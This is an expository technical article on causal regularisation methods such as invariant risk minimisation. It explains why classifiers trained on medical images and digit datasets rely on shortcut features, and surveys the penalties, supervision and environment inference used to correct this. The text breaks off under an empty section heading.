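# Causal regularisation: training penalties that stop models relying on irrelevant features

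## Why trained models rely on irrelevant features

Causal regularisation methods add a penalty to a machine-learning model's loss, the number that training minimises. The penalty grows when the model's predictions rely on features that accompany the correct output in the training data but do not determine it. For example, an image classifier might recognise cows by the grass around them, or a diagnostic model's diagnosis might change with the hospital that produced the scan. Such models can score well on data that resemble their training data and badly on data from elsewhere.

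Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured the hospital case using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems, the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. They scored classifiers by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pneumonia case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it (0.5 is guessing). A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital reached 0.861. A network trained on pooled NIH and Mount Sinai data reached 0.931 on new images from the two together, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within NIH, and 0.815 in Indiana, which had supplied no training data. A good part of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the two hospitals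 apart. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans.

The Indiana score is based on 39 pneumonia cases and has a wide confidence interval (0.745 to 0.885), so it would be weak evidence alone. Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment to isolate the cause. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two training hospitals, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying how the cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on patients from the training hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network's score on the training hospitals' patients rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

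Later work found the same weakness in COVID-19 detectors and pathology models. DeGrave and colleagues (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that COVID-19 detectors lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on tissue images for laboratories to adapt to particular diagnoses. All ten strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from, and biological features outweighed the centre in only one, and only slightly. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) attributes the centre's signature to staining, scanner hardware, surgical technique and laboratory protocol. Encoding the centre is harmful only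 if it affects predictions, which it did here. De Jong and colleagues traced errors in cancer type to images of other classes from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which introduces a prostate cancer benchmark, cites a survey of 20 pathology foundation models in which none was fully robust, even after corrections to both the stain colours and the activations.

### How ordinary training takes up shortcuts

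Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the training examples and searches for the model f with the lowest average loss:

average loss = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its correct output, n the number of examples and ℓ a measure of how wrong the prediction is. The training procedure computes how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the average, then moves every weight in the direction that lowers it. The model can therefore come to rely on any feature that lowers the average. The formula does not include the reason a feature and an output go together, so training treats a left-or-right marker in the corner of the film the same way as an opaque patch in the lung.

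More data from the same source will not stop a model relying on the marker. Fokoué (2026) points out in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* that ERM on data from one source converges on the best predictor for that source, and that predictor uses the marker if the marker carries information there. Using the marker is right for new scans from the same source, but it can cause errors when the source changes.

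*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that recognition systems identified cows on alpine pasture but missed or misnamed them on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a thought experiment in which green pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Each country is an *environment*, meaning data collected under one set of conditions. The cow's shape is a *relevant feature* because its relation to the correct output comes from the task itself and should hold in new settings. The pasture is a *shortcut feature* (many papers say "spurious") because it predicts the label in the training data without determining it, so the relation may not hold elsewhere.

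The classifier receives only pixels. Shape, background and lighting are *latent variables*, unobserved factors that helped generate the picture. The network computes a vector of internal activations, its *representation*, from the pixels and uses it to make a prediction. This representation may mix traces of all these factors. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy* is accuracy on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data, such as pictures of cows on sand.

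Arjovsky and colleagues also built a dataset in which they controlled how well each feature predicts the label. They labelled each image of a handwritten digit 0 or 1 according to whether the digit was below five, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time at best. They coloured the images red or green, making colour agree with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does during training, at about 85%. A network trained by ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test, far worse than random guessing. The same kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test.

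### Causal diagrams and interventions

Within a single environment, you can't tell from the strength of a correlation whether it is a shortcut. That depends on how the data was generated, which is usually drawn as a causal diagram with one node for each variable, an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no loops. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses a classic diagram with four variables. The season influences how long a lawn sprinkler runs and how much rain falls, and the sprinkler and rain both make the pavement slippery.

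An *intervention* changes how one of the variables comes about. If the farmer switches the sprinkler on for ten minutes whatever the season, the arrow from season to sprinkler disappears from the diagram and everything else stays. Seeing a sprinkler run is evidence about the season, and therefore about the rain, but switching it on by hand isn't. Statisticians write p(slippery | sprinkler) when the sprinkler is only observed and p(slippery | do(sprinkler)) when someone switches it on, and the two probabilities can differ.

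The X-ray problem can be drawn as a similar diagram. The hospital influences how common pneumonia is among its patients and also determines the markers on the film. This makes it a *confounder*, a common cause of both, and there is no arrow between pneumonia and marker. Moving to a new hospital amounts to an unplanned intervention on the markers, and the old association between marker and disease disappears.

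A three-variable example from Arjovsky and colleagues puts numbers on the damage. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

X₁ ← noise of variance σ²
Y ← X₁ + noise of variance σ²
X₂ ← Y + noise of variance 1

Least squares regression of Y on both inputs gives X₁ the coefficient 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the coefficient σ²/(σ² + 1). These are 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment where σ² is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 where it is 20. Using X₂ cuts the mean squared error in the σ² = 10 environment from 10 to about 0.9, so ERM puts nearly all the weight on X₂. If an intervention then holds X₂ at one million, the prediction is off by about 900,000. Predicting Y to be equal to X₁ remains exactly as accurate as before, and regression on X₁ alone gives the coefficient 1 in every environment.

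X₂ is a shortcut here because the mechanism that produces it can change. Being an effect of Y is not enough to make a feature a shortcut. An opaque patch in the lung is an effect of pneumonia, and doctors rely on it because the biology that produces it is much the same everywhere.

### Invariance as a statistical test

The rule "predict X₁" still works after the intervention because the mechanism that produces Y was left alone. The whole field builds on the principle that a causal mechanism stays the same when other parts of the system change. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) traces this principle to the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo and illustrates it with weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different spreads of altitude, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs between them. The distribution of temperature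 at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both countries, since the same physics produces it, but the distribution of altitude at a given temperature need not be.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the principle into a test on observed variables. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, takes a target, a list of candidate causes, and data from several environments. For every subset of the candidates, it tests whether a regression of the target on that subset has the same coefficients and error distribution in every environment. It rejects the subsets that fail at significance level α and returns the variables common to all the remaining subsets.

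In one of their gene-knockout examples, the activity of a target gene varied more in the knockout data than in the ordinary data, so the empty subset failed. Once they accounted for the activity of one other gene, they found no significant difference, so the subset containing that gene passed.

The true set of direct causes passes its test with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, any variable common to all the subsets that pass must be a direct cause, so the chance of selecting even one false cause is at most α. This guarantee assumes that no environment changes the target's mechanism and, in the basic version, that no hidden variable influences both the target and its candidate causes.

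This caution means that the method identifies no causes when there is only one environment, because there is nothing to compare and the empty subset passes. The number of subsets also doubles with each candidate cause, so twenty candidates give about a million. Arjovsky and colleagues add that in their three-variable example the test would reject even the true cause, because the noise in Y differs between environments. Their larger objection is that, for images, causal relations hold between the objects shown, hardly between pixels, so there is no list of candidate causes until a network has computed a representation of the image.

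### Adding a penalty to the loss

Causal regularisation therefore works inside training, on the model as it forms. Its general shape is

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The training objective adds λ times the penalty to the task loss, which is usually the ERM average. When λ = 0, this is just ERM. When λ is larger, using a shortcut improves the objective only if it lowers the task loss by more than λ times what it adds to the penalty. In the coloured-digit data, ignoring colour lowers a model's training accuracy by about 14 points. The task loss is still necessary because a network that gives the same output for every input depends on no shortcut but is useless.

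A penalty can act on *variation between environments*. It grows when the best predictor on top of the representation differs from one environment to the next; the best-known example is invariant risk minimisation, proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues. A penalty can also act on *dependence on a labelled attribute*, such as the hospital's name, if someone has recorded it. Or it can act on *sensitivity to a latent direction*, a direction in activation space along which one concept varies. This penalty grows with the change in output when the activations move in that direction. In each case, someone has to supply information that the training loss lacks, whether a division into environments, attribute labels or a direction that represents the unwanted concept.

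Most networks already train with a penalty of the same algebraic form. *Weight decay* adds λ times the sum of the squared weights, so it penalises large weights whatever they are for. Zech and colleagues used weight decay (at 0.0001), and their networks still relied on the hospital. Penalising size can even favour a shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues construct a case in which predicting from the true cause needs weights of around a million and predicting from a shortcut needs weights of around a millionth, so the shortcut incurs a much smaller penalty. The numbers are contrived, but a large green texture is probably easier to detect than the outline of a cow.

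*Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality* (2021) shows that a penalty's effect depends on which features it applies to. The method sorts features into causal, spurious and remaining groups, and gives each group its own penalty weight. On counterfactual examples, which are altered versions of ordinary ones, performance rose as the penalty on spurious features increased and fell as the penalty on causal features increased. Performance on the ordinary test set hardly changed.

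### Other uses of the name

"Causal regularisation" is a loose term. *Causal Regularization* (Bahadori, Chalupka et al., 2017) uses it for a penalty that steers models of health records towards causally interpretable solutions. *Adaptive-CaRe* (2026) penalises the contribution of input features that a causal analysis has marked as non-causal. It measures each contribution as the feature's value times the gradient of the output. Both methods are closely related to those described above.

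In statistics, "causal regularisation" also refers to shrinking regression coefficients to reduce bias from confounding. A hidden common cause of X and Y biases the coefficients, and collecting more data does not remove the bias. Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, showed that under one model of confounding this bias behaves just like the error from a small sample, so the standard penalties on coefficient size, ridge and lasso, reduce both. Ridge is weight decay for linear regression, so this is a case where penalising size does help with a causal problem. It helps because the confounding in Janzing's model is spread at random across all the inputs, not concentrated in an identifiable shortcut. Janzing asks readers not to quote the result without its strong assumptions.

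Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, use the term "causal regularization" for *anchor regression*, which comes closer to penalising variation between environments. It splits the prediction error into a part that varies linearly with the environment and a remainder, and multiplies the environmental part by a number γ. At γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. Under suitable assumptions, larger values pull the coefficients towards the causal ones. Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, study the same trade-off between fitting the available data and keeping the error stable on data from elsewhere. In more recent work on shrinkage, *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders* (2026) found in simulations that choosing the penalty by predictive accuracy alone selected settings with a high causal error.

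## Deciding what the model should ignore, and what labels that takes

The most direct way to decide what a model should ignore is to sort the features by hand, as in *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*. This is feasible for words, which people can list and read, but hardly for pixels or activations. Most methods therefore use indirect evidence, and the right kind depends on how the shortcut got into the data.

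### Three ways a shortcut arises

In the diagrams below, Y is the label and Z is the latent variable behind the shortcut, such as colour or tone. The arrow from Z points to the part of the input where the shortcut appears.

The label Y can cause the shortcut Z (Y → Z → input). In Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits, for example, the colour depends on the label.

A hidden common cause U can produce both the label Y and the irrelevant feature Z: Y ← U → Z → input. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, by Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, gives the example of predicting from a product review's text whether customers will vote it helpful. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and book reviews may also get more helpful votes. A cheerful tone then predicts helpfulness, even if it doesn't make a review more useful. U is the type of product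 here, and the hospital in the X-ray example.

Selection can also create the link, as in Y → S ← Z → input, where S is whether an example gets into the dataset. Suppose a training set for predicting film ratings includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies have that many, but among horror films only the excellent ones do. In the training set, horror is then correlated with high ratings, even if genre and rating are unrelated in the full catalogue. The developer may be able to remove this shortcut by collecting the data differently.

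In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted all three kinds of shortcut in three text datasets. For the first kind, they inserted a marker before words such as "the" and "of" that matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. Across the nine combinations of shortcut and dataset, ERM scored between 74% and 93% on new data resembling the training data, and between 12% and 76% when the shortcut was reversed. The experiment shows that ordinary training can pick up a shortcut from any of the three sources, although planted markers are tidier than most real shortcuts.

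### Whether the input causes the label

Predicting a review's helpfulness is a *causal* task, because customers vote after reading the review, so the input causes the label. Diagnosing pneumonia from an X-ray is *anti-causal*, because the disease produces the opaque patch. Image classification can be either. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) note in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* that the image comes before the label when a person classifies an existing picture, but after it when people set out to photograph a given object.

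The direction determines what a penalty should require. Veitch and colleagues want predictions that stay the same when Z alone changes, which they call *counterfactual invariance*. Nobody can observe the same patient's scan as another hospital would have made it, so they derive conditions that can be checked in ordinary data:

- In an anti-causal task, predictions must be independent of Z among examples with the same label.
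- In a causal task with a hidden common cause and no selection, predictions must be independent of Z over all examples together.
- In a causal task with selection and no common cause, the first condition applies again, provided that the link between Y and Z is purely spurious.

The two conditions are generally incompatible, and enforcing the wrong one can leave the shortcut in place or discard useful information. For example, pneumonia labels were far more common among chest X-rays from Mount Sinai than among those from NIH, so a penalty that required the same distribution of predictions at both hospitals would count correct diagnoses as reliance on the hospital.

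### Four kinds of supervision

*Environment labels* usually take no extra work, since whoever collected the data has often recorded the hospital, website or year for every example. They can help against a shortcut nobody has thought of, because using them doesn't require identifying the shortcut. But the shortcut's link with the label has to differ between environments, and there must be enough environments for the penalty to work. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that if the shortcut is equally strong in both training environments, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) can't detect it and reduces to ERM. They also cite earlier work on sentence pairs, in which using the corpus's genres as environments brought little benefit, while environments built to differ in a known bias worked better.

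A *group label* records both an example's class and the value of its shortcut feature. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, has four groups because it contains photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, each pasted onto a land or water background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 training images. Annotators can supply these labels only after someone has identified the background as a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that many correction methods need group labels for at least a representative subset of the data and that such labels rarely exist in practice, though software that clusters a model's explanations can sometimes produce them.

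A few hand-made labels may be enough if a classifier can fill in the rest. *SpurCon* (2026) uses ten hand-labelled images per group, or 40 for Waterbirds, to estimate the shortcut's value in the remaining images. The estimates reached an AUC of 95.4% on Waterbirds and 97.3% on the chest X-rays of CheXpert, but only 80.9% on the skin images of ISIC 2020. The full method still beat its baseline when a fifth of the hand-made labels were wrong.

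Annotators can also mark the region of an image that matters. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) estimates that this costs about 3.6 cents per image, compared with 1.2 cents for an ordinary class label, and argues that the extra cost is worthwhile because its method needs at most a third as many images. Marking regions does not help with a shortcut spread over the whole image, such as a colour cast.

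*Counterfactual pairs* are inputs that differ only in the irrelevant part. Different photographs of the same person come close to this. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen grouped such photographs and penalised differences between the predictions for them, without specifying the irrelevant feature. One experiment trained a model to tell men from women on data in which the people wearing glasses were mostly men. Only 500 of the 16,982 training images belonged to these same-person groups. When the test reversed the link with glasses, the penalty cut the error rate from 38.5% to 24.1%. On test images like the training data, it raised the error rate from 2.0% to 5.9%. The penalty would not have discouraged a shortcut that never changes between photographs of the same person.

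For text, someone usually has to write the second version. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while changing as little else as possible. Unlike in the photographs, the relevant part changes and the rest stays. When these pairs are added to the training data, a word like "horror" appears equally often with both labels and no longer predicts either. Each revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65, plus $0.15 for each check. The whole study, which also covered sentence pairs, employed 713 workers and cost $10,778, or about 94 cents for each revised text in the final datasets. *CORE* (2022) reports a similar rate of $0.75 per example.

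*Examples of a concept* are a set of inputs that contain the unwanted concept and a set that do not. Software uses the two sets to compute a direction in the network's activations. The method in *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) needs only a yes-or-no label per image and also handles shortcuts with no particular location, such as brightness. *FastCAV* (2025) recommends at least 60 examples per concept. More examples make the direction more stable, but *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) warns that a large set can still represent the concept badly. If every picture of a collar also shows a man in a suit, the direction may represent the suit or the man rather than the collar.

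| Supervision | Who supplies it | For how many examples | Published count or cost | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment labels | Whoever collected the data | All | Often already on record | Shortcuts equally strong in every environment |
| Group labels | Annotators, once someone has named the shortcut | All, or a small sample that a classifier extends | 10 images per group (*SpurCon*); 1.2 cents for an ordinary image label (*Machine Learning from Explanations*) | Shortcuts that nobody has named |
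| Counterfactual pairs | Repeat photographs or paid writers | A few per cent of the images; thousands of texts | 500 of 16,982 images (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen); $0.65 per text revision and $0.15 per check (Kaushik and colleagues) | With repeat photographs, shortcuts that stay the same within every pair |
| Concept examples | Someone who can recognise the concept | Dozens per concept | At least 60 (*FastCAV*) | Other shortcuts, or a second concept mixed into the examples |

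A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can start with a few dozen group labels or concept examples. Environment labels and repeat photographs are more useful when the shortcut is unknown.

### Inferring environments from a biased model

Researchers have looked for ways to do without this annotation. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) uses an ordinary model's mistakes to divide the data. Its method, EIIL, first trains a reference model by ERM and holds it fixed. It then gives every training example a probability of belonging to environment 1 or 2, and adjusts these probabilities until the reference model violates the invariance condition as much as possible. Finally, it trains a new model on the two inferred environments.

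If the reference model relies only on colour, the most extreme split puts the digits whose colour agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Predicting from colour is then always right in the first environment and always wrong in the second, so an invariance penalty strongly discourages the new model from using colour.

On the coloured digits, EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM. On Waterbirds, it raised *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, from 60.3% to 78.7%. Group DRO, which uses the true group labels and trains to reduce the loss on the worst-performing group, reached 84.6%. The gain was smaller on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, where worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%.

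EIIL depends on the reference model having learned the shortcut. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying how many of the digit labels they flipped at random. When they flipped fewer than 10%, shape predicted the label better than colour did, so ERM learned shape and performed well. EIIL then built its environments around shape instead of colour and failed. They also still needed group labels for the CivilComments validation data, because they chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy.

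### Two datasets that no unlabelled method can tell apart

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, showed that a better way of splitting the data can't fix this weakness. Their counterexample uses two features, which can be thought of as a digit's shape and colour, and two ways of generating the data.

Dataset A has the same proportions as the coloured digits. Shape, the relevant feature, agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, and colour 80% in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2. In dataset B, the task is really about colour. The label follows colour 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first and 70% in the second. With 5,000 pictures per environment, the expected counts are:

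| What agrees with the label | A, env. 1 | A, env. 2 | B, env. 1 | B, env. 2 | Pooled total, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 3,000 | 3,375 | 3,400 | 2,975 | 6,375 |
| Shape only | 750 | 375 | 600 | 525 | 1,125 |
| Colour only | 1,000 | 1,125 | 850 | 1,275 | 2,125 |
| Neither | 250 | 125 | 150 | 225 | 375 |

The pooled totals are identical, so any algorithm given only pictures and labels must treat the two datasets alike, and whichever feature it uses will be wrong for one of them. Collecting more pooled data would only estimate the same four proportions more precisely. The environment labels show which feature agrees with the label equally often in both environments. In A, shape agrees 3,750 times in each environment, while colour agrees 4,000 times in the first and 4,500 in the second. In B, colour agrees 4,250 times in each, while shape agrees 4,000 times in the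 first and 3,500 in the second.

Lin and colleagues built both datasets from real digit images, and the shortcut matched the label in only 10% of test images. EIIL scored 67.2% on A and 17.8% on B. ERM showed the opposite pattern, scoring 14.5% on A and 80.1% on B. IRM with the true environments scored 66.4% on A and 84.7% on B.

They also proved a general version, which says that for any data such a process can generate, another process produces the same distribution but makes at least one of the old shortcuts a relevant feature. A method without labels can therefore succeed only by assuming something about shortcuts. EIIL in effect assumes that the feature ERM prefers is the one to drop, a judgement about relevance that is often reasonable for photographs.

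### What extra information is enough

Full environment labels aren't always necessary. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses extra information about each example, such as when or where a photograph was taken. It learns to split the data by this information in a way that maximises the invariance penalty, while the model learns to minimise the total loss.

Write H(Y | A) for the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach when predicting Y from A. The extra information has to meet two conditions:

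H(Y | relevant features, environment) = H(Y | relevant features), for every division it allows

H(Y | shortcut) − H(Y | shortcut, environment) ≥ C > 0, for each shortcut and at least one division

The first condition is that knowing the environment does not help predict the label once the relevant features are known. The second is that every shortcut's relation to the label changes in some division of the data. Lin and colleagues show that, under further technical assumptions, the two conditions are sufficient for ZIN to find the relevant features when it chooses among features already separated from one another. Both are also necessary, because the method discards a relevant feature if the first fails and keeps a shortcut if the second fails.

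The first condition rules out information that is a direct cause or effect of the label. It also rules out assigning examples to environments individually based on their inputs and labels, as EIIL does. Such an algorithm can put most of one class in one environment and most of the other class in another, which makes even a relevant feature look unstable.

Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise land cover in satellite data from outside Africa, then tested them on data from Africa. ERM scored 58.3%, ZIN with climate variables 62.5% and ZIN with latitude and longitude 66.1%. The researchers attribute the gap between the two ZIN scores to climate variables containing information about the land cover itself, which breaks the first condition. EIIL scored 64.8% without any extra information, so using badly chosen metadata can give worse results than using none.

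*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) sets two conditions for the inferred groups. *Falsity exposure* requires the relation between the label and each informative part of the shortcut features to vary across groups. *Label balance* requires every group to have the same class proportions. EIIL's groups meet both conditions on the coloured digits, but not in general. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the ratio of one class to another was 2.87 in one inferred group and 0.17 in the other.

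A second shortcut can break the first condition. Suppose a picture has a telltale colour and a telltale patch, each linked to the label but otherwise unrelated, and colour is the stronger of the two. Splitting the examples by whether colour predicts the label correctly leaves the patch equally predictive in both groups, so an invariance penalty does not discourage the model from using it. Chen and colleagues built such a dataset, on which a model using shape alone would score about 75%. EIIL with the IRM penalty scored 50.6%, the same as ERM.

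Chen and colleagues' own method, SCILL, keeps splitting the data by the reference model's output until that output predicts the label poorly within every group, and then reweights the examples to balance the classes. It scored 62.5%. These scores come from models chosen on data like the training set. When they chose models on data like the test set, EIIL rose to 63.6% and SCILL to 67.5%. SCILL has a theoretical guarantee only if the reference model relies on shortcuts alone. For sentence pairs, the reference model used hand-crafted features of syntax, so a person had already decided what the final model should ignore.

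### When the judgement is wrong or contested

If someone marks a relevant feature as irrelevant, the penalty removes information that the model needs. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, argue that a strict division into spurious and non-spurious attributes makes such mistakes costly. They estimate how much each attribute affects the label:

effect of a = P(Y = 1 | do(a = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(a = 0))

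The penalty then grows with the squared difference between this estimate and the change in the model's prediction when the attribute changes. An attribute with an estimated effect of 0.3 can keep about that much influence, while one with an estimated effect of zero should have none. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear setting, the method chooses the right classifier as long as the estimates rank the attributes correctly. The true effect can be worked out if annotators label from the input alone and someone can generate versions of the input with the attribute changed. Unobserved attributes that also affect the label can make this impossible.

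Some features are partly relevant. In Veitch and colleagues' product-review example, an enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful. Tone then affects length, which affects the label. A model that is fully invariant to tone has to ignore length as well, even if length predicts helpfulness everywhere. The developer has to decide whether losing that information is acceptable.

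A feature's relevance can also depend on the class. Dreyer and colleagues let users apply their penalty to a single class, so that removing a concept from one prediction does not remove it from others where it is useful.

Researchers don't agree on what makes a feature irrelevant. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, classified 287 papers by their grounds for calling a correlation spurious, with some papers counted more than once. The most common ground was failure to generalise (44%), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%), social harm (28%) and difference from how humans do the task (18%). Only 12 papers, or 4%, used a causal definition.

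These criteria can conflict. Tide height and night-time brightness are correlated because both depend on the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, but it is stable enough to be useful for prediction. Relying on a stable correlation can also be ethically unacceptable.

Deciding what is irrelevant can be difficult even for an ordinary photograph. Bell and Wang discuss a picture from ImageNet, a large image dataset, that shows an angler posing with a fish. Its only label is "tench", so the person counts as irrelevant, though the photographer might have disagreed. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask whether grey is an essential part of an elephant or whether a coloured elephant is still an elephant. In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, two workers revised each film review, and the places they edited overlapped by only about 25%. Some difference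 is expected, since there are many ways to turn a bad review into a good one.

Bell and Wang also criticise papers for asking that a model generalise without saying to what. No correlation holds under every possible distribution, so without a stated target every correlation would count as spurious. Whether a background counts as a shortcut may depend on whether the new pictures come from another city or another continent, so the developer has to decide where the model should work before choosing environments or paying for labels.

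## Penalising relationships that change between environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides a model into a representation Φ and a classifier w that turns the representation into a prediction. It aims to learn a Φ for which the same classifier weights are best in every environment, even when w is fitted separately in each one with Φ held fixed. A Φ that contains only the animal's shape should meet this condition. If Φ contains the pasture behind the cows, the best weights differ between the two countries because the link between pasture and cows is stronger in one than in the other.

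### The two-level problem

Write Rᵉ for the *risk* in environment e, which is the average loss there. Arjovsky and colleagues state the problem as

minimise over Φ and w:  Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to:  w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every environment e

The first line is ERM with equal weight on each environment, and the second adds the invariance constraint. With squared error or cross-entropy, the best classifier predicts the average label for each value of the representation. The constraint therefore requires E[Y | Φ(X) = h] to be the same in every environment, for every value h that occurs in all of them. The spread of the labels around that average may still differ between environments.

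Each constraint contains its own optimisation. Testing a small change in Φ would require refitting a classifier in every environment and knowing how the best classifiers change with Φ. With a neural network, that is far too much computation to repeat at each training step.

### From the constraint to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty on how far w is from being the best classifier in each environment. Gradient descent can't find the minimum of the obvious measure, the distance between w and the environment's own best weights. In their three-variable example, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. If the representation is the pair (X₁, cX₂), the right answer is c = 0. In an environment where σ² = 1, the best classifier gives X₂ a weight of 0.5, so its weight on cX₂ is 50 at c = 0.01 and 500 at c = 0.001. The distance from the correct classifier (1, 0) therefore grows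 as c approaches zero, then drops to zero at c = 0.

They instead measured how far w is from satisfying the equations that define the least-squares solution. Up to a constant, this is the squared gradient of the risk with respect to w. In the same example it equals c²σ⁴, which falls smoothly to zero.

In this version, training can shrink the penalty without changing any prediction. For example, multiplying Φ by 0.001 and w by 1,000 makes the penalty a million times smaller. Fixing w prevents this and, in principle, doesn't restrict the model, since Φ can make any change to the predictions that w would have made.

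What should the fixed value be? Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear predictors and convex losses, a single number is enough. A vector of coefficients v can be split into a representation and a classifier that is optimal in every environment exactly when

v · ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 in every environment

The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes when all the model's outputs are multiplied by a number w, measured at w = 1. So the classifier can be the number 1, a "dummy" that never changes, and Φ becomes the whole network. The result is the practical version, IRMv1:

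minimise over Φ:  Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (d/dw Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The penalty checks whether scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would reduce the loss in any environment. This is a much weaker test than refitting a whole classifier, and *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reports that IRMv1 does not reliably reach the invariance it was designed for. Arjovsky and colleagues have a guarantee that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments, but it applies only to linear models and requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied environments, where d is the number of inputs and r the rank of the representation. They tried to find a similar guarantee for nonlinear models but could not.

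When training uses small random batches, each batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, and squaring that estimate would add the noise variance to the penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore multiply the gradients from two separate batches of the same environment, which gives the correct penalty on average.

The penalty can also be used outside ordinary classification. *CARE* (2026), a method for predicting people's intended behaviour, applies it to a contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of matching examples together and pushes others apart. The method takes the gradient with respect to a small output layer held at fixed reference values. The paper notes that a low penalty does not establish invariance, and that stability on new groups has to be measured.

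### The penalty for a binary classifier

For a yes-or-no task, let z be the network's *logit*, the log-odds it assigns to "yes", and let y be 1 or 0. With the dummy classifier included, the predicted probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−wz))

and the cross-entropy loss is −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p). The derivative of this loss with respect to wz is p − y, and the derivative of wz with respect to w is z. By the chain rule, then, at w = 1,

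gᵉ = mean over environment e of (p − y) · z

and the IRMv1 penalty is the sum of the squared gᵉ. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, use the corresponding formula for logistic regression, where each feature takes the place of z.

gᵉ is positive when the model is overconfident in environment e and negative when it is underconfident. In the coloured digits, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so a classifier that uses colour alone does best on the pooled data by predicting with probability 0.85, or a logit of ±1.73. In the 80% environment, gᵉ = (0.85 − 0.80) × 1.73 = 0.087, so shrinking the logits would reduce the loss. In the 90% environment, gᵉ is −0.087, so enlarging them would reduce it. A classifier that uses shape alone predicts with probability 0.75 and is right 75% of the time in both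 environments, so both of its gradients are zero.

However, the penalty on colour, which is the sum of the two squared gradients, is only 0.015. The summed cross-entropy is 0.85 for colour and 1.12 for shape, so λ must exceed about 19 before the objective is lower for shape than for colour.

*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) interprets gᵉ as a changing weight on the ERM gradient. Training on an environment proceeds almost as usual when gᵉ is near zero. When gᵉ is large, the penalty changes how much each example counts, in opposite directions depending on whether the model is overconfident or underconfident in that environment.

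### A worked example with two environments

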